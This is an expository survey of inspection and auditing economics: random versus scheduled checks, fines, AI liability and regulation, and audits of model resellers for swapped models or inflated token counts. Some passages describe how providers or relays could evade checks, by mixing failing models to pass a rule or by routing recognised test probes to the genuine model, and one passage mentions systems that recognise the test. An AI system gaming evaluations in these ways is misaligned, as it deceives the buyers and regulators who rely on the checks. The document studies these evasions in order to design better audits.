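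A developer with a small review budget could announce that it will concentrate its reviews in one area. Suppose it can review 1% of a retailer's batches, and deterrence requires a 30% chance of review. Spreading the reviews evenly would deter nobody. Concentrating them on a product line that accounts for 3% of batches would raise the review rate there to a third, above the 30% needed. The other 97% of batches would get no reviews, so this makes sense only if the even spread was achieving nothing.

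Real drivers differ in how much they gain from speeding. Lazear finds that announcing checks is better when most people's gains are too large for thinly spread checks to deter, and keeping them secret is better when most gains are small. He applies the same reasoning to school exams. Young children, who find learning hard, do better with a list of the ten words on Friday's spelling test, while graduate students can be told only the subject.

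Whether to announce inspections also depends on the overseer's aims. Suppose a taxpayer owes $30 on each of ten items, auditors can check two, and each item they catch costs him $100, including the tax. If the auditors keep their choice secret, he cheats on all ten and pays $200. If they announce the two items, he pays the $60 he owes on those and cheats on the other eight. An authority that wanted to collect the most money would therefore keep its choice secret, even though secrecy deters no cheating in this case.

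### Publicised crackdowns

The six announced roads were no more dangerous than the other four. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) explain in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* why police might single out an arbitrary group for checks and tell its members in advance. In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two halves apart. If they check at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, and 50 people commit crimes. If they check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, and eye colour is unrelated to criminality, the number falls to 25.

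The police never need to divide people into more than two groups, one checked heavily and one lightly, whatever the mix of people. Checking everyone equally is the best policy when each additional check deters fewer people than the one before, because concentrating checks then gains nothing.

The scheme works only if people can't move between groups. Citizens can't change their eye colour, but an operator may be able to route a payment through a product line the developer has not singled out.

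Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to mid-2003. The police had two radar machines and announced some checks through newspapers, radio and the internet. Each announcement gave a section of motorway and a six-hour window, but not the direction or the exact place and time, so drivers still faced only a chance of a check. The theory predicts that police with a larger budget will announce more crackdowns without making each one more intense. The budget, which limited how many tickets the police could issue, more than doubled between 2000 and 2002.

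| Year | Tickets | Share of road sections and time windows with an announced check | Chance of a check on the A14 motorway, if announced | Chance on the A14 on days with no announcement | Vehicles ticketed at announced checks | Vehicles ticketed at unannounced checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33,951 | 1.2% | 26% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 2001 | 45,264 | 1.4% | 30% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
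| 2002 | 78,136 | 6.2% | 24% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

The police did roughly what the theory predicts. Announced checks became five times as common, while the chance of a check within an announced window stayed near a quarter. The chance of a check on other days remained small but doubled, which the theory does not predict.

The effect on drivers looks modest. An announcement raised the chance of a check at least tenfold, yet the share of passing vehicles that got a ticket was only 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points lower at announced checks, except in the first half of 2003, when it was higher (1.8% against 1.2%). These raw shares don't adjust for differences in road, season or time of day, and some drivers won't have heard the announcements. Eeckhout and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the value of the lives saved by additional enforcement was close to its cost.

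### Fixed dates and window dressing

The drivers in Lazear's model decide separately on each road. When the overseer announces an inspection date, the inspected party also has to consider whether care taken today will still be visible then.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Occasionally something changes, such as a key engineer leaving, and the firm's care at that moment affects whether quality becomes high or low. Quality then stays the same until the next change. Inspectors publish what they find, and the firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high.

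Care taken today benefits the firm only if its result survives until the next inspection, and the firm gives less weight to later benefits. If the next inspection is t years away, today's care is worth a fraction e^(−(r + λ)t) of what it would be worth just before an inspection, where r is the firm's discount rate and λ is the rate at which changes arrive. The firm takes care at all times only if this fraction, averaged over the possible dates of the next inspection, never falls below a threshold that rises with the cost of care.

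Suppose r + λ is 1 per year and the threshold is 0.5. The fraction falls to 0.5 when the next inspection is 8.3 months away, so fixed inspections can be at most 8.3 months apart if the firm is to take care throughout. If the inspector comes on the same date every year, the firm will neglect quality for 3.7 months after each visit and take care for the 8.3 months before the next. Economists call this window dressing, which means behaving well only when or where one expects a check. A later section covers air-quality readings under part-time monitoring, which can be used to test this prediction.

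If the inspector instead comes at random, with the same chance every day regardless of when she last came, an average of one visit a year is enough. The fraction then averages exactly 0.5 at every moment. The annual schedule used the same number of visits but gave the firm more reason to be careful than necessary just before a visit and too little just after.

Inspections at fixed intervals give the regulator more information than random ones. The regulator knows the firm's quality just after an inspection, so another visit a week later would add almost nothing, and random visits sometimes come that close together. Varas and colleagues conclude that fixed reviews are best when the regulator mainly wants information and the firm needs little pressure, while random inspections at a constant rate are best when the regulator mainly wants effort from the firm. They cite restaurant hygiene inspections,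 which are random because a kitchen could clean up for an announced visit, and the aircraft checks that US rules require every 400 to 600 flight hours.

A regulator that wants both can combine the two. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" with no checks. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list from which it draws at a constant rate. The immediate inspections make up for the period without checks. The table shows policies that keep the firm in the example careful throughout.

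| Holiday after an inspection | Chance of inspection when it ends | Later inspections | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | At random, once a year on average | 12 months |
| 3 months | 28% | At random, once a year on average | 11.6 months |
| 6 months | 65% | At random, once a year on average | 10.2 months |
| 8.3 months | 100% | None needed | 8.3 months |

A three-month pause in inspections has very little downside here and avoids the visits from which the regulator would learn least. The regulator can also adjust the length of the pause based on the result of the last inspection.

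These results assume that the regulator commits to its policy and that the firm is motivated by its reputation rather than by fines. Varas and colleagues expect that fines, or a firm that cares about quality for its own sake, would make fixed dates more attractive.

The constant rate also depends on the overseer having only one kind of check. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) studies an employer who can choose both how precise the monitoring is and how often it produces a bad report. Bad reports still arrive at random and lead to dismissal, but they become rarer and more precise the longer the employee stays. Dismissal is a bigger threat to someone who expects to keep a good job, so the employer needs fewer reports to keep him working.

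### Breakdowns and breakthroughs

The annual visit failed because the firm had time to recover from its neglect. But if nobody can alter or delete a log, a reviewer in December can still find a missing approval from January.

If every inspection reveals any past neglect, and an agent found to have neglected the work loses the job, random and fixed inspection dates can work equally well unless the agent's conduct affects how long the job lasts. When it does, random inspections give better incentives if the agent has to avoid a breakdown, and fixed dates give better incentives if the agent has to achieve a breakthrough, according to a result summarised in *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024).

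An inspection on a random date can deter neglect more than one on a fixed date, because an earlier date adds more to the threat of punishment than a later date takes away. Suppose a guard at a chemical plant prevents accidents if he does his job, but each month of neglect brings a 50% chance of an accident that closes the plant and ends his job. An inspection can punish a neglectful guard only if he still has a job to lose when it comes. If the inspection comes after two months, the chance of that is 25%. If it is equally likely to come after one month or three, the chance is 50% or 12.5%, which averages about 31%. The average date is the same, and so is the cost to the owner, because a careful guard is always there to be inspected. Economists would say that neglect makes the guard effectively more impatient.

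With only two possible dates, however, a guard who gets through the first month without an inspection knows he has two months until the next one, and he may start to neglect his work. If the chance of inspection is constant, he never knows he has time before the next one.

Now suppose a researcher's project ends when she makes a discovery. Each month of work gives her a 50% chance of finishing, but if she does no work, the project never ends. An inspection after one, two or three months will find an idle researcher still there. If we ignore discounting, a random date therefore deters idleness no better than a fixed one, and it costs the funder more. A hard-working researcher has a 25% chance of still being at work after two months, so the funder pays for an inspection fixed at that date 25% of the time. If the inspection is equally likely to come after one month or three, the funder pays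 31% of the time.

If evidence of neglect builds up only gradually, a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new, which favours regular spacing even for some guards. When neglect makes an accident very likely, random timing is still worthwhile, but the best policy starts with a pause after each inspection, much like the holiday in the previous table.

### Predictable inspections and voluntary disclosure

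In all these examples the inspector keeps to the announced policy. Achim and Knoepfle ask what happens when the inspector can't commit to a policy and the firm reports on its own compliance. Their opening example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work.

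In their model the firm always knows whether it complies, but even a careful firm sometimes falls out of compliance. The best arrangement without commitment works as follows:

- While the firm reports that it complies, it pays nothing, and the inspector visits at fixed intervals.
- When the firm reports a breach, it pays a lump sum and a running fine, and inspections stop until it complies again.
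- If an inspection reveals a false report, the firm pays the largest possible penalty.

The lump-sum fine grows with the time since the last inspection, so a firm that discovers a breach pays less if it reports now than if it reports later. Without this increase, a firm that discovered a breach early in the cycle could keep quiet and hope to fix it before the next visit.

Fixed dates keep the inspector from skipping visits. Like the investor who audits honest borrowers, she would rather save the money. But if she misses a scheduled visit, the firm notices at once, concludes that nobody is watching and stops taking care. She would lose more from this than she saved by skipping the visit. If the visits were secret and random, the firm could not tell that she had skipped one. Achim and Knoepfle prove that she gains nothing from randomising if she cannot commit to an inspection policy.

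The inspector does gain if she can commit to random visits. Suppose care costs the firm $100,000 a year and gives it a 90% chance of being compliant after each change that could put it out of compliance. Such changes arrive about every 13 months, the largest possible penalty is about $2.5 million, and the discount rate is 10% a year. Under Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, an inspector who can't commit has to visit after every 26 months of unbroken reported compliance, while one who can commit to random visits needs to come only about once every ten years of compliance. A known, distant date does little to deter the firm from hiding a breach now. The growing fines also leave an honest firm worse off, so it has less to lose when caught lying.

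The disagreement with Varas and colleagues therefore comes from the assumption about commitment. Voluntary disclosure on its own favours random inspections. An overseer who receives honest reports already knows how the firm is doing, so she no longer needs fixed inspections to find out. But disclosure also gives her less reason to inspect at all, which makes a promise of random inspections harder to believe.

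An overseer can reduce its own temptation to skip inspections. In German banking supervision, one authority schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out, so the body that decides on an audit doesn't save money by cancelling it. An overseer of many firms can inspect a fixed share of them each year and publish the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021. Hiring an outside firm to do all the inspecting is less useful, because that firm may also be tempted to skip visits.

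### Concealment and the size of the fine

A firm can also prepare for an inspection by hiding a violation rather than ending it. Money spent on hiding lowers the recognition rate q in the deterrence condition. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, summarise earlier work by Malik, who found that hiding can undermine Becker's case for the largest possible fine. A larger fine gives violators more reason to hide, and the resources they spend on hiding benefit nobody else.

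Suppose an inspector recognises a violation 50% of the time, and a firm can reduce this to 25% by spending $20,000 on altered records and a rehearsed tour. If the firm knows when the inspector is coming, hiding the violation saves money once the fine exceeds $80,000, because hiding lowers the expected fine by a quarter of the full amount. If the inspector comes unannounced in one month out of ten, the firm has to pay for the concealment every month, so hiding saves money only if the fine exceeds $800,000.

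Dechenaux and Samuel find that the best fine is the largest possible one when inspections are a surprise, even though hiding is costly, but it may be lower when the regulator announces them. The result depends partly on the assumption that hiding makes more difference when inspectors look harder. Raising the fine while cutting inspection effort then has two opposing effects on hiding, since the higher fine encourages it and the weaker inspections make it less useful. Langlais had earlier shown that the second effect can be strong enough to restore Becker's conclusion.

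The example also assumes that the firm can't set up its concealment in the hour between the inspector's arrival and her first look at the records. If it can, a surprise visit is effectively an announced one. This matters for software, where someone may be able to change a setting or withhold a file in minutes. An inspector could reduce the risk by having the system continuously copy its records to storage that the firm can't alter.

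### A developer that does safety work and product research

AI developers employ some people whose jobs resemble a guard's and others whose jobs resemble a researcher's. Someone who protects a model from theft or reads misuse alerts at night succeeds when nothing happens, which suggests random inspections. A team trying to build a new product or a better safety test is looking for a breakthrough, so its funder can review it at fixed milestones. Safety work includes both kinds of job, so the best timing for inspections depends on the particular job.

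The guard's accident is public and ends his employment, whereas a stolen model or a faulty payment tool may go unnoticed for months, and the developer may stay in business after the problem is discovered. A neglectful developer would then still be there for a late inspection, which removes much of the argument for random dates that relies on the guard example. Fading evidence would still be a reason for random dates, because an inspector who comes on a known date can count the people reading alerts that night but not those who were there three months earlier.

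Product research can also change a company's incentives for safety work. Suppose a developer can release a model two months sooner by skipping a safety test, and the overseer loses most of its influence once the model is on sale. Skipping the test then shortens the period in which an inspection can help. A review on a fixed date may come too late, so the overseer would need either random inspections or a rule that every model be reviewed before release. Such a rule also suits a regulator that wants information, because the regulator probably knows least about a model when it is new.

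Random visits work only if developers believe they will happen. A new agency with a few inspectors and no record would struggle to convince them. It could start by publishing fixed dates, so that developers would notice a missed visit, and by naming a few activities it can check thoroughly, as the police do in Lazear's example with two officers and ten roads.

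## Models of AI developers, operators and sellers under partial checking

Most of the models so far have one party that takes risks and one that checks. With AI systems, two companies often share the risk-taking, because the developer decides how reliable the system is and the operator decides whether to verify its output. A rule that makes one company more careful can therefore lead the other to take less care.

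### Liability for hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false output from an AI system. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the developer or the operator should pay for the harm hallucinations cause.

Their operator is an expert, such as an architect choosing between a proven design and a new one. The example here uses the numbers behind one of their graphs, read as thousands of dollars. The new design earns the architect an extra $4,000, but there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe, in which case other people lose $20,000 and she suffers $4,000 of damage to her reputation. Without further information, she should stay with the proven design, because the new one loses $3,200 on average once the harm to others is included.

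An architect can buy advice from an AI system, which gives the right answer when it is reliable and a random one when it hallucinates. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but nobody outside the company sees how much it spends. The architect can check a recommendation for $200, and a check exposes 80% of hallucinations.

If the architect is liable, she makes the best decision for everyone, given how reliable the system is. She ignores the system when it is reliable less than 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, she checks each time it recommends the new design, and above 89% she follows it without checking. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because it bears none of the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that its customer can't see.

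If the developer is liable, each percentage point of reliability saves it $30 in expected damages per use, so it invests in reliability. The architect then risks only her reputation, an expected loss of at most $1,200 against a gain of $4,000, so she follows every recommendation of the new design without checking.

De Chiara and colleagues' formulas give the following average gains, after subtracting harm to others and the cost of checks and investment.

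| Reliability before any investment | Gain if the operator is liable | Gain if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,120 (she checks) | $990 (reliability rises to 63%) |
| 70% | $1,740 (she checks) | $1,780 (reliability rises to 80%) |
| 90% | $2,360 (she doesn't check) | $2,600 (reliability rises to 98%) |

Operator liability can be the better rule only where it makes the operator check. If she would not check even when liable, because the system is already very reliable or checking costs too much, making her liable loses the developer's investment and gains nothing. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves, in this example when reliability passes about 65%.

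Better checking can also make the system less reliable. An architect with more reputation to lose might check even when the developer is liable. Since she would catch 80% of hallucinations, each point of reliability would save the developer $6 instead of $30, so the developer would invest less in it.

A compromise would make the developer liable only if the operator had checked. De Chiara and colleagues find that operators then check too much, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer. For low-risk activities, this wasteful checking is more tempting when the checks are poor, because the developer is liable if a check misses the hallucination. Courts would also need proof that the operator checked, and often of what she found.

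The trade-off depends on customers being unable to see how reliable the system is. If they could, they would pay more for a better one, and operator liability would lead to efficient investment as well as efficient checking. Trustworthy public tests would therefore strengthen the case for making operators liable. The model also assumes that whoever is liable can pay, which small operators often can't.

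### Regulators who see only test results

An outside regulator may have to judge a system from a sample of its answers, because the provider keeps its data and training methods secret. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when the regulator can keep out every provider that breaks a rule without losing any that comply. In their model, each provider knows how its system performs on average. The regulator sees only a sample, but it can charge an entry fee and issue licences whose value depends on the test results.

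Suppose a rule requires a system to answer more than 90% of questions correctly. The regulator charges $90 per test question and grants a licence worth $100 for each correct answer. A provider with 92% accuracy expects to gain $2 per question and enters the market, while one with 88% accuracy expects to lose $2 and stays out. The fee deters the less accurate provider even if the test has only one question, because the provider has to decide before it knows the result. Without the fee, the regulator would need a large sample to distinguish the two.

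Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists exactly when the failing systems form a credal set, which mainly requires that any random mixture of failing systems also fails. The 90% rule meets this requirement because a mixture of systems below 90% also averages below 90%.

If a rule sets requirements for separate groups of customers, a fee that keeps out providers who break it may also keep out some who comply. Suppose each of two groups must get correct answers more than 65% of the time. System A is right 90% of the time for one group and 50% for the other, and system B is the reverse, so both fail. A provider that picks between them with equal probability for each request gives both groups correct answers 70% of the time and passes. On average, this mixture earns halfway between what A and B earn, so a fee high enough to keep out both A and B also keeps out the mixture, even though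 it complies.

Singh and colleagues regard such mixing as a way around the rule, since neither model has improved. One could reply that both groups do get the accuracy the rule demands. Either way, the regulator cannot exclude A and B while admitting the mixture. The same problem arises when a provider must pass every test on a checklist, because mixing two systems that fail different tests may produce one that passes them all. A regulator can treat every such mixture as a failure, but then it rejects some providers that comply.

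The result assumes that providers know their own performance and care only about average profit. It also assumes that a system performs the same way for the regulator as for customers, so it does not cover providers that recognise the test.

### Private regulators and users as auditors

A government could also pay private firms to do the checking. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which AI companies may neglect safety and private regulators may or may not be good at detecting it. It compares a "bounty", which pays a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, with a "vigilant" incentive, which pays unless the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. Bounties destabilise the market, while vigilant incentives can sustain one that deters unsafe behaviour if the regulators detect it well enough.

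The inspection game suggests why bounties might work badly. When companies follow the rules, there are no violations to catch, so a regulator paid only in bounties loses its income and has to leave or stop checking. A vigilant fee still pays the regulator when companies comply. But it does not fully remove the temptation to skip checks, because a regulator that never checks also keeps its fee as long as there are no violations to miss. The government would also need to recheck some companies itself to find out what the regulator missed.

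Users are another possible source of checks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd* (Yang, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) models a developer that promises differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the promise. Changing one person's record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and 2.7 for ε = 1. A developer that promises ε = 0.1 but secretly uses ε = 1 adds less noise, so it can sell a more accurate product.

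Users see the product's outputs and try to judge whether the developer has kept its promise. Getting information takes effort, especially for users with less expertise or access. Users who find it hard learn little and stay close to their initial beliefs, so they are likely to miss more violations. The developer anticipates this and strays less from its promise when users can get information easily.

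In this model, the number of auditors matters less than how easily they can get the information they need. The model assumes that an irresponsible developer never keeps its promise exactly, so it cannot show that user audits end the violation, only that they reduce its size. It also assumes that someone imposes a penalty when users detect a violation.

### Insurance

Liability deters less when somebody else pays the damages. The operator in the earlier example saves $20,000 by skipping a safety test, but takes a one in 1,000 risk of a $50 million accident. It runs the test if it is uninsured and can afford the damages. If it has full insurance at a fixed premium, it skips the test because an accident would cost it nothing extra.

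The insurer now bears the loss. It can make the operator pay the first part of any damage, but in this example that part would have to exceed $20 million to make the test worthwhile for the operator. It can refuse claims when the operator broke the terms of the policy. Or it can inspect the operator's records and charge more when tests are missing. If it checks one update in ten, a surcharge of just over $200,000 for each missing test it finds restores the operator's incentive to test.

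Insurance can give the operator with only $5 million a reason to run the test, which it never had before. If the law requires it to buy $50 million of cover, an insurer will charge a premium that reflects the whole risk, and the operator can lower that premium by testing. The insurer has a strong motive to check on the operator because it bears nearly all of the loss when it covers the damage. In the inspection game, violations become rarer as the overseer's own loss grows.

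Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, defines a "net regulatory effect" as one where the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. He expects more room for this effect where uninsured firms would be careless anyway, because they have few assets, expect a government rescue, are racing for market share or are overconfident. He expects less room where customers already punish companies for bad products.

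Insurers do not always make the effort. Trout cites critics who describe insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. He thinks that insurance could make frontier AI developers safer but probably won't without a legal mandate. He favours a narrow mandate that covers catastrophic risks and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. The mandate would also bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the question, although he states that it did not fund the research.

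### Paying model sellers for quality

Selling access to a language model is a clear case of moral hazard. The seller runs the model on its own machines, and the buyer pays a fixed price per token (a word or piece of a word) for each request. A seller that secretly uses a cheaper model keeps the money it saves. Even a good model sometimes answers badly, so a poor answer is weak evidence that the seller switched models.

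*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying according to a quality score instead. Suppose a buyer wants a model that writes code that passes its tests 60% of the time, but the seller could save $1 per task by using a model that passes 50% of the time. If the buyer pays only for code that passes, using the better model raises the seller's chance of payment by ten percentage points, so a payment of $10 per pass just covers the extra dollar. The buyer then pays $6 per task on average. If the cheaper model passed only 40% of the time, $5 per pass would be enough and the average would fall to $3.

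In general, the smallest possible top payment is

b / (1 − R)

where b is the most that the seller could save by switching and R is the sum of two error rates. One is the chance that the cheaper model's work passes (50% in the example), and the other is the chance that the better model's work fails (40%). R is then 0.9, which gives the $10 above. The less well a quality test separates the models, the more the buyer has to pay.

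The buyer can score one task in ten at random and pay $100 for each scored pass. This gives the seller the same average incentive as scoring every task and paying $10 per pass, as long as the seller can't tell which tasks the buyer will score and doesn't mind the extra risk.

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts from the benchmark scores of small and large versions of the Llama 2 and CodeLlama models. The easier of two sets of programming problems required higher payments because the models' pass rates on it were closer together. Buyers usually don't know a seller's exact costs, and allowing for that uncertainty raised payments by about 15% on both sets. On a conversation benchmark, the lowest average payment rose from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens.

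These results are calculated, and the contracts were not tested with actual sellers. The calculations assume that the buyer knows how often each model scores well on the buyer's kind of task, which benchmarks may not show. They also assume that the buyer can withhold payment but can't fine the seller, which is why the buyer in the example pays so much more than the extra dollar of cost.

### Testing for a swapped model

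Buyers who pay by the token can test what they receive. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a seller might substitute a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a retrained variant or a different company's model. The buyer has to detect a substitution from the answers alone, without accusing honest sellers too often.

Partial swaps are much harder to detect than complete ones. Suppose the real model answers 70% of a buyer's test questions correctly and the substitute 50%. The buyer needs about 90 answers from the seller and as many from the real model to have an 80% chance of detecting a complete swap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the seller swaps only a quarter of requests, accuracy falls by five percentage points instead of 20, and the buyer needs about 1,400 answers from each.

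Choosing questions carefully reduces these numbers. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to a model and often charge less than its developer. They picked 25 questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 answered reliably and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed, and asked each one five times. They also simulated sellers that swapped a known share of answers. The table shows how often their test flagged a seller.

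| Model sold | Cheaper substitute | 10% swapped | 25% swapped | 50% swapped | All swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

A relay that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna would have a 4% chance of detection per audit, so a penalty would have to be 25 times the saving to deter it. These figures are optimistic, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using answers from the same substitutes. The test raised no false alarms in simulations without swapping, but those simulations reused only two sets of genuine answers for each model.

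The test flagged seven of the ten real relays that charged less than the developers and two of the ten that charged the same or more. This gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, against 100% for the developer's own service. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a flag. The relays may have changed or the test may be noisy, so a single audit can mislead.

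In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, often in countries that the developers do not serve. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them, covering 24 combinations of service and model. They mainly used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to a set of probing questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (46%) matched a model other than the one sold.

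Zhang and colleagues measured error rates by setting up six services of their own, three honest and three dishonest. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases and missed 19% of swaps. At a 3% false-flag rate, fewer than one of 24 honest services would be flagged on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain the eleven flags.

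Some of the matches are odd, though. Two of the eleven were to a larger model than the one sold, from the same family, which a seller trying to save money would be unlikely to choose. Two services claiming to sell GPT-5 matched a small open model, yet scored only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A small model would probably do much worse, so the fingerprinting may have identified the wrong substitute. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution rather than proof, and draw no conclusion about intent.

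Fingerprint tests can also miss a decline in quality. All three services passed the test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have used the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced to save money.

Honest sellers can differ too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that companies hosting the same open model may compress it differently, limit request length or add their own safety filters. With 80 queries, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of complete swaps and only 8% of small changes in how randomly the model picks its words. But it also flagged 61% of changes in reasoning effort, which a seller might make honestly or to cut costs.

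A relay that recognised the test questions could send only those to the real model. Wu and colleagues did not test for such evasion. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing probes into ordinary requests every day or every few thousand requests, which makes the probes harder to recognise and catches sellers that switch models later.

Both field studies use the developer's own service as the standard, so they can detect a reseller that departs from it, but not a developer that quietly serves all its customers something cheaper than what it advertised.

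### Overstated token counts

A seller can also deliver the right model but inflate the bill. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and the buyer usually can't see which split the model used. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a seller that bills "Tangier, Morocco" as seven tokens when the model produced four.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives sellers a reason to report splitting text into more tokens than the model actually generated, even if they have to reveal the probabilities from which the model picks its tokens. Finding the longest split that would still look plausible is computationally hard, but a seller can use a shortcut to find one long enough to be profitable. The paper proposes charging by the character, which the buyer can count. At an average of four characters per token,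 a price of $10 per million tokens is equivalent to $2.50 per million characters. The seller would then gain nothing by misreporting the split, though it would still gain from longer answers.

Buyers who still pay by the token can audit the counts with a sequential test, which lets them check the evidence after every answer and stop as soon as it is strong enough. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token* builds such a test from betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets repeatedly that the reported counts are too high, on terms that would be fair or unfavourable to her if the seller were honest. She accuses the seller if her stake reaches $20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening with an honest seller, however often she checks. With an ordinary test, the risk of a false accusation would grow if she repeated it after every answer.

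The evidence of inflated counts in practice is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and to the developers, and five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developer did. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether these relays had added hidden instructions to each request, which would use real tokens, or had altered the count.

Six relays let customers see their account balance, and all six charged the listed price for the tokens they reported, to the cent. One of the six had reported extra tokens and charged for them. A customer who checked that relay's invoice against its usage report would have found no error.

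## Controlled experiments with people and firms

In the models so far, people weigh what they gain from a violation against the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Experimenters can test whether real people do this by changing the penalty or the review rate for some people, ideally chosen at random, and not for others. In a laboratory, they can see every violation, but the stakes are small and the tasks artificial. In the field, people's jobs and money are at stake, but the experimenters have to measure violations that people are trying to hide.

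### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the penalty paradox, the prediction that a heavier penalty makes inspectors check less often and leaves the number of violations unchanged. The 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectors and half potential thieves for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. The potential thieves could steal from each other, and each inspector watched one of them.

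A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on a check and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. The penalty for getting caught was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. About half of the subjects started with the low penalty and the rest with the high one.

The inspection game's formulas predict a theft rate of 50% (5/10) at both penalties, and an inspection rate that falls from 83% (5/6) to 20% (5/25) when the penalty rises. The table compares these predictions with the observed rates. The observed ranges cover the middle half of the 15 rounds played at each penalty.

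| | Predicted | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The inspectors checked less often when the penalty was high, but the drop was only about a fifth of the predicted one. The penalty quadrupled while inspections fell by about a quarter, so the expected penalty for a theft rose from about 3 points to about 10. The theft rate fell by about 20 percentage points.

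Neither side played to maximize its earnings. When the penalty was low, a theft earned players 5 points and lost them about 3 on average, yet they chose not to steal about a third of the time. When the penalty was high, a theft lost them about 5 points on average, but they still stole more than 40% of the time.

To explain this, Rauhut and Junker simulated players whose decisions mixed calculation with random noise. Noise pulls the inspection rate towards 50%. At the low penalty, it lowers inspections below the predicted 83%, so stealing is profitable and thefts rise. At the high penalty, it raises inspections above the predicted 20%, and thefts fall. The simulated rates resembled the observed ones when noise made up about half of each decision. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational.

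That conclusion goes further than the data, although the evidence that thefts fell is stronger than the evidence for why. All the observed rates lie between about 30% and 70%, so almost any model that moves its predicted rates towards the middle would fit them fairly well. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of noise they chose. Players who disliked stealing, or inspectors who enjoyed catching thieves, might have produced similar numbers.

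Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports the same pattern from an experiment with the same design and the same number of subjects. The two papers probably analyse the same data, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Rauhut adds that people learn only slowly in inspection situations. If so, inspectors might have cut back further with more than 15 rounds at each penalty.

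The inspectors also learned after every round whether the player they watched had stolen, even if they had not checked. Real overseers lack this advantage. A developer that skips a batch of refund logs does not find out later what was in them, so it would have more trouble than these inspectors estimating how often operators break the rules, and therefore adjusting its review rate.

### Call centres that stopped hearing about false pledges

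*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied a US company that raised money for non-profit organisations by telephone from 16 call centres. Staff earned a bonus for pledges above a target, which gave them a reason to invent some, so the company called back a sample of the people who had supposedly pledged. It deducted false pledges from the employee's incentive pay and could eventually dismiss anyone with unusually many. Each call-back cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few would be enough to prevent false pledges.

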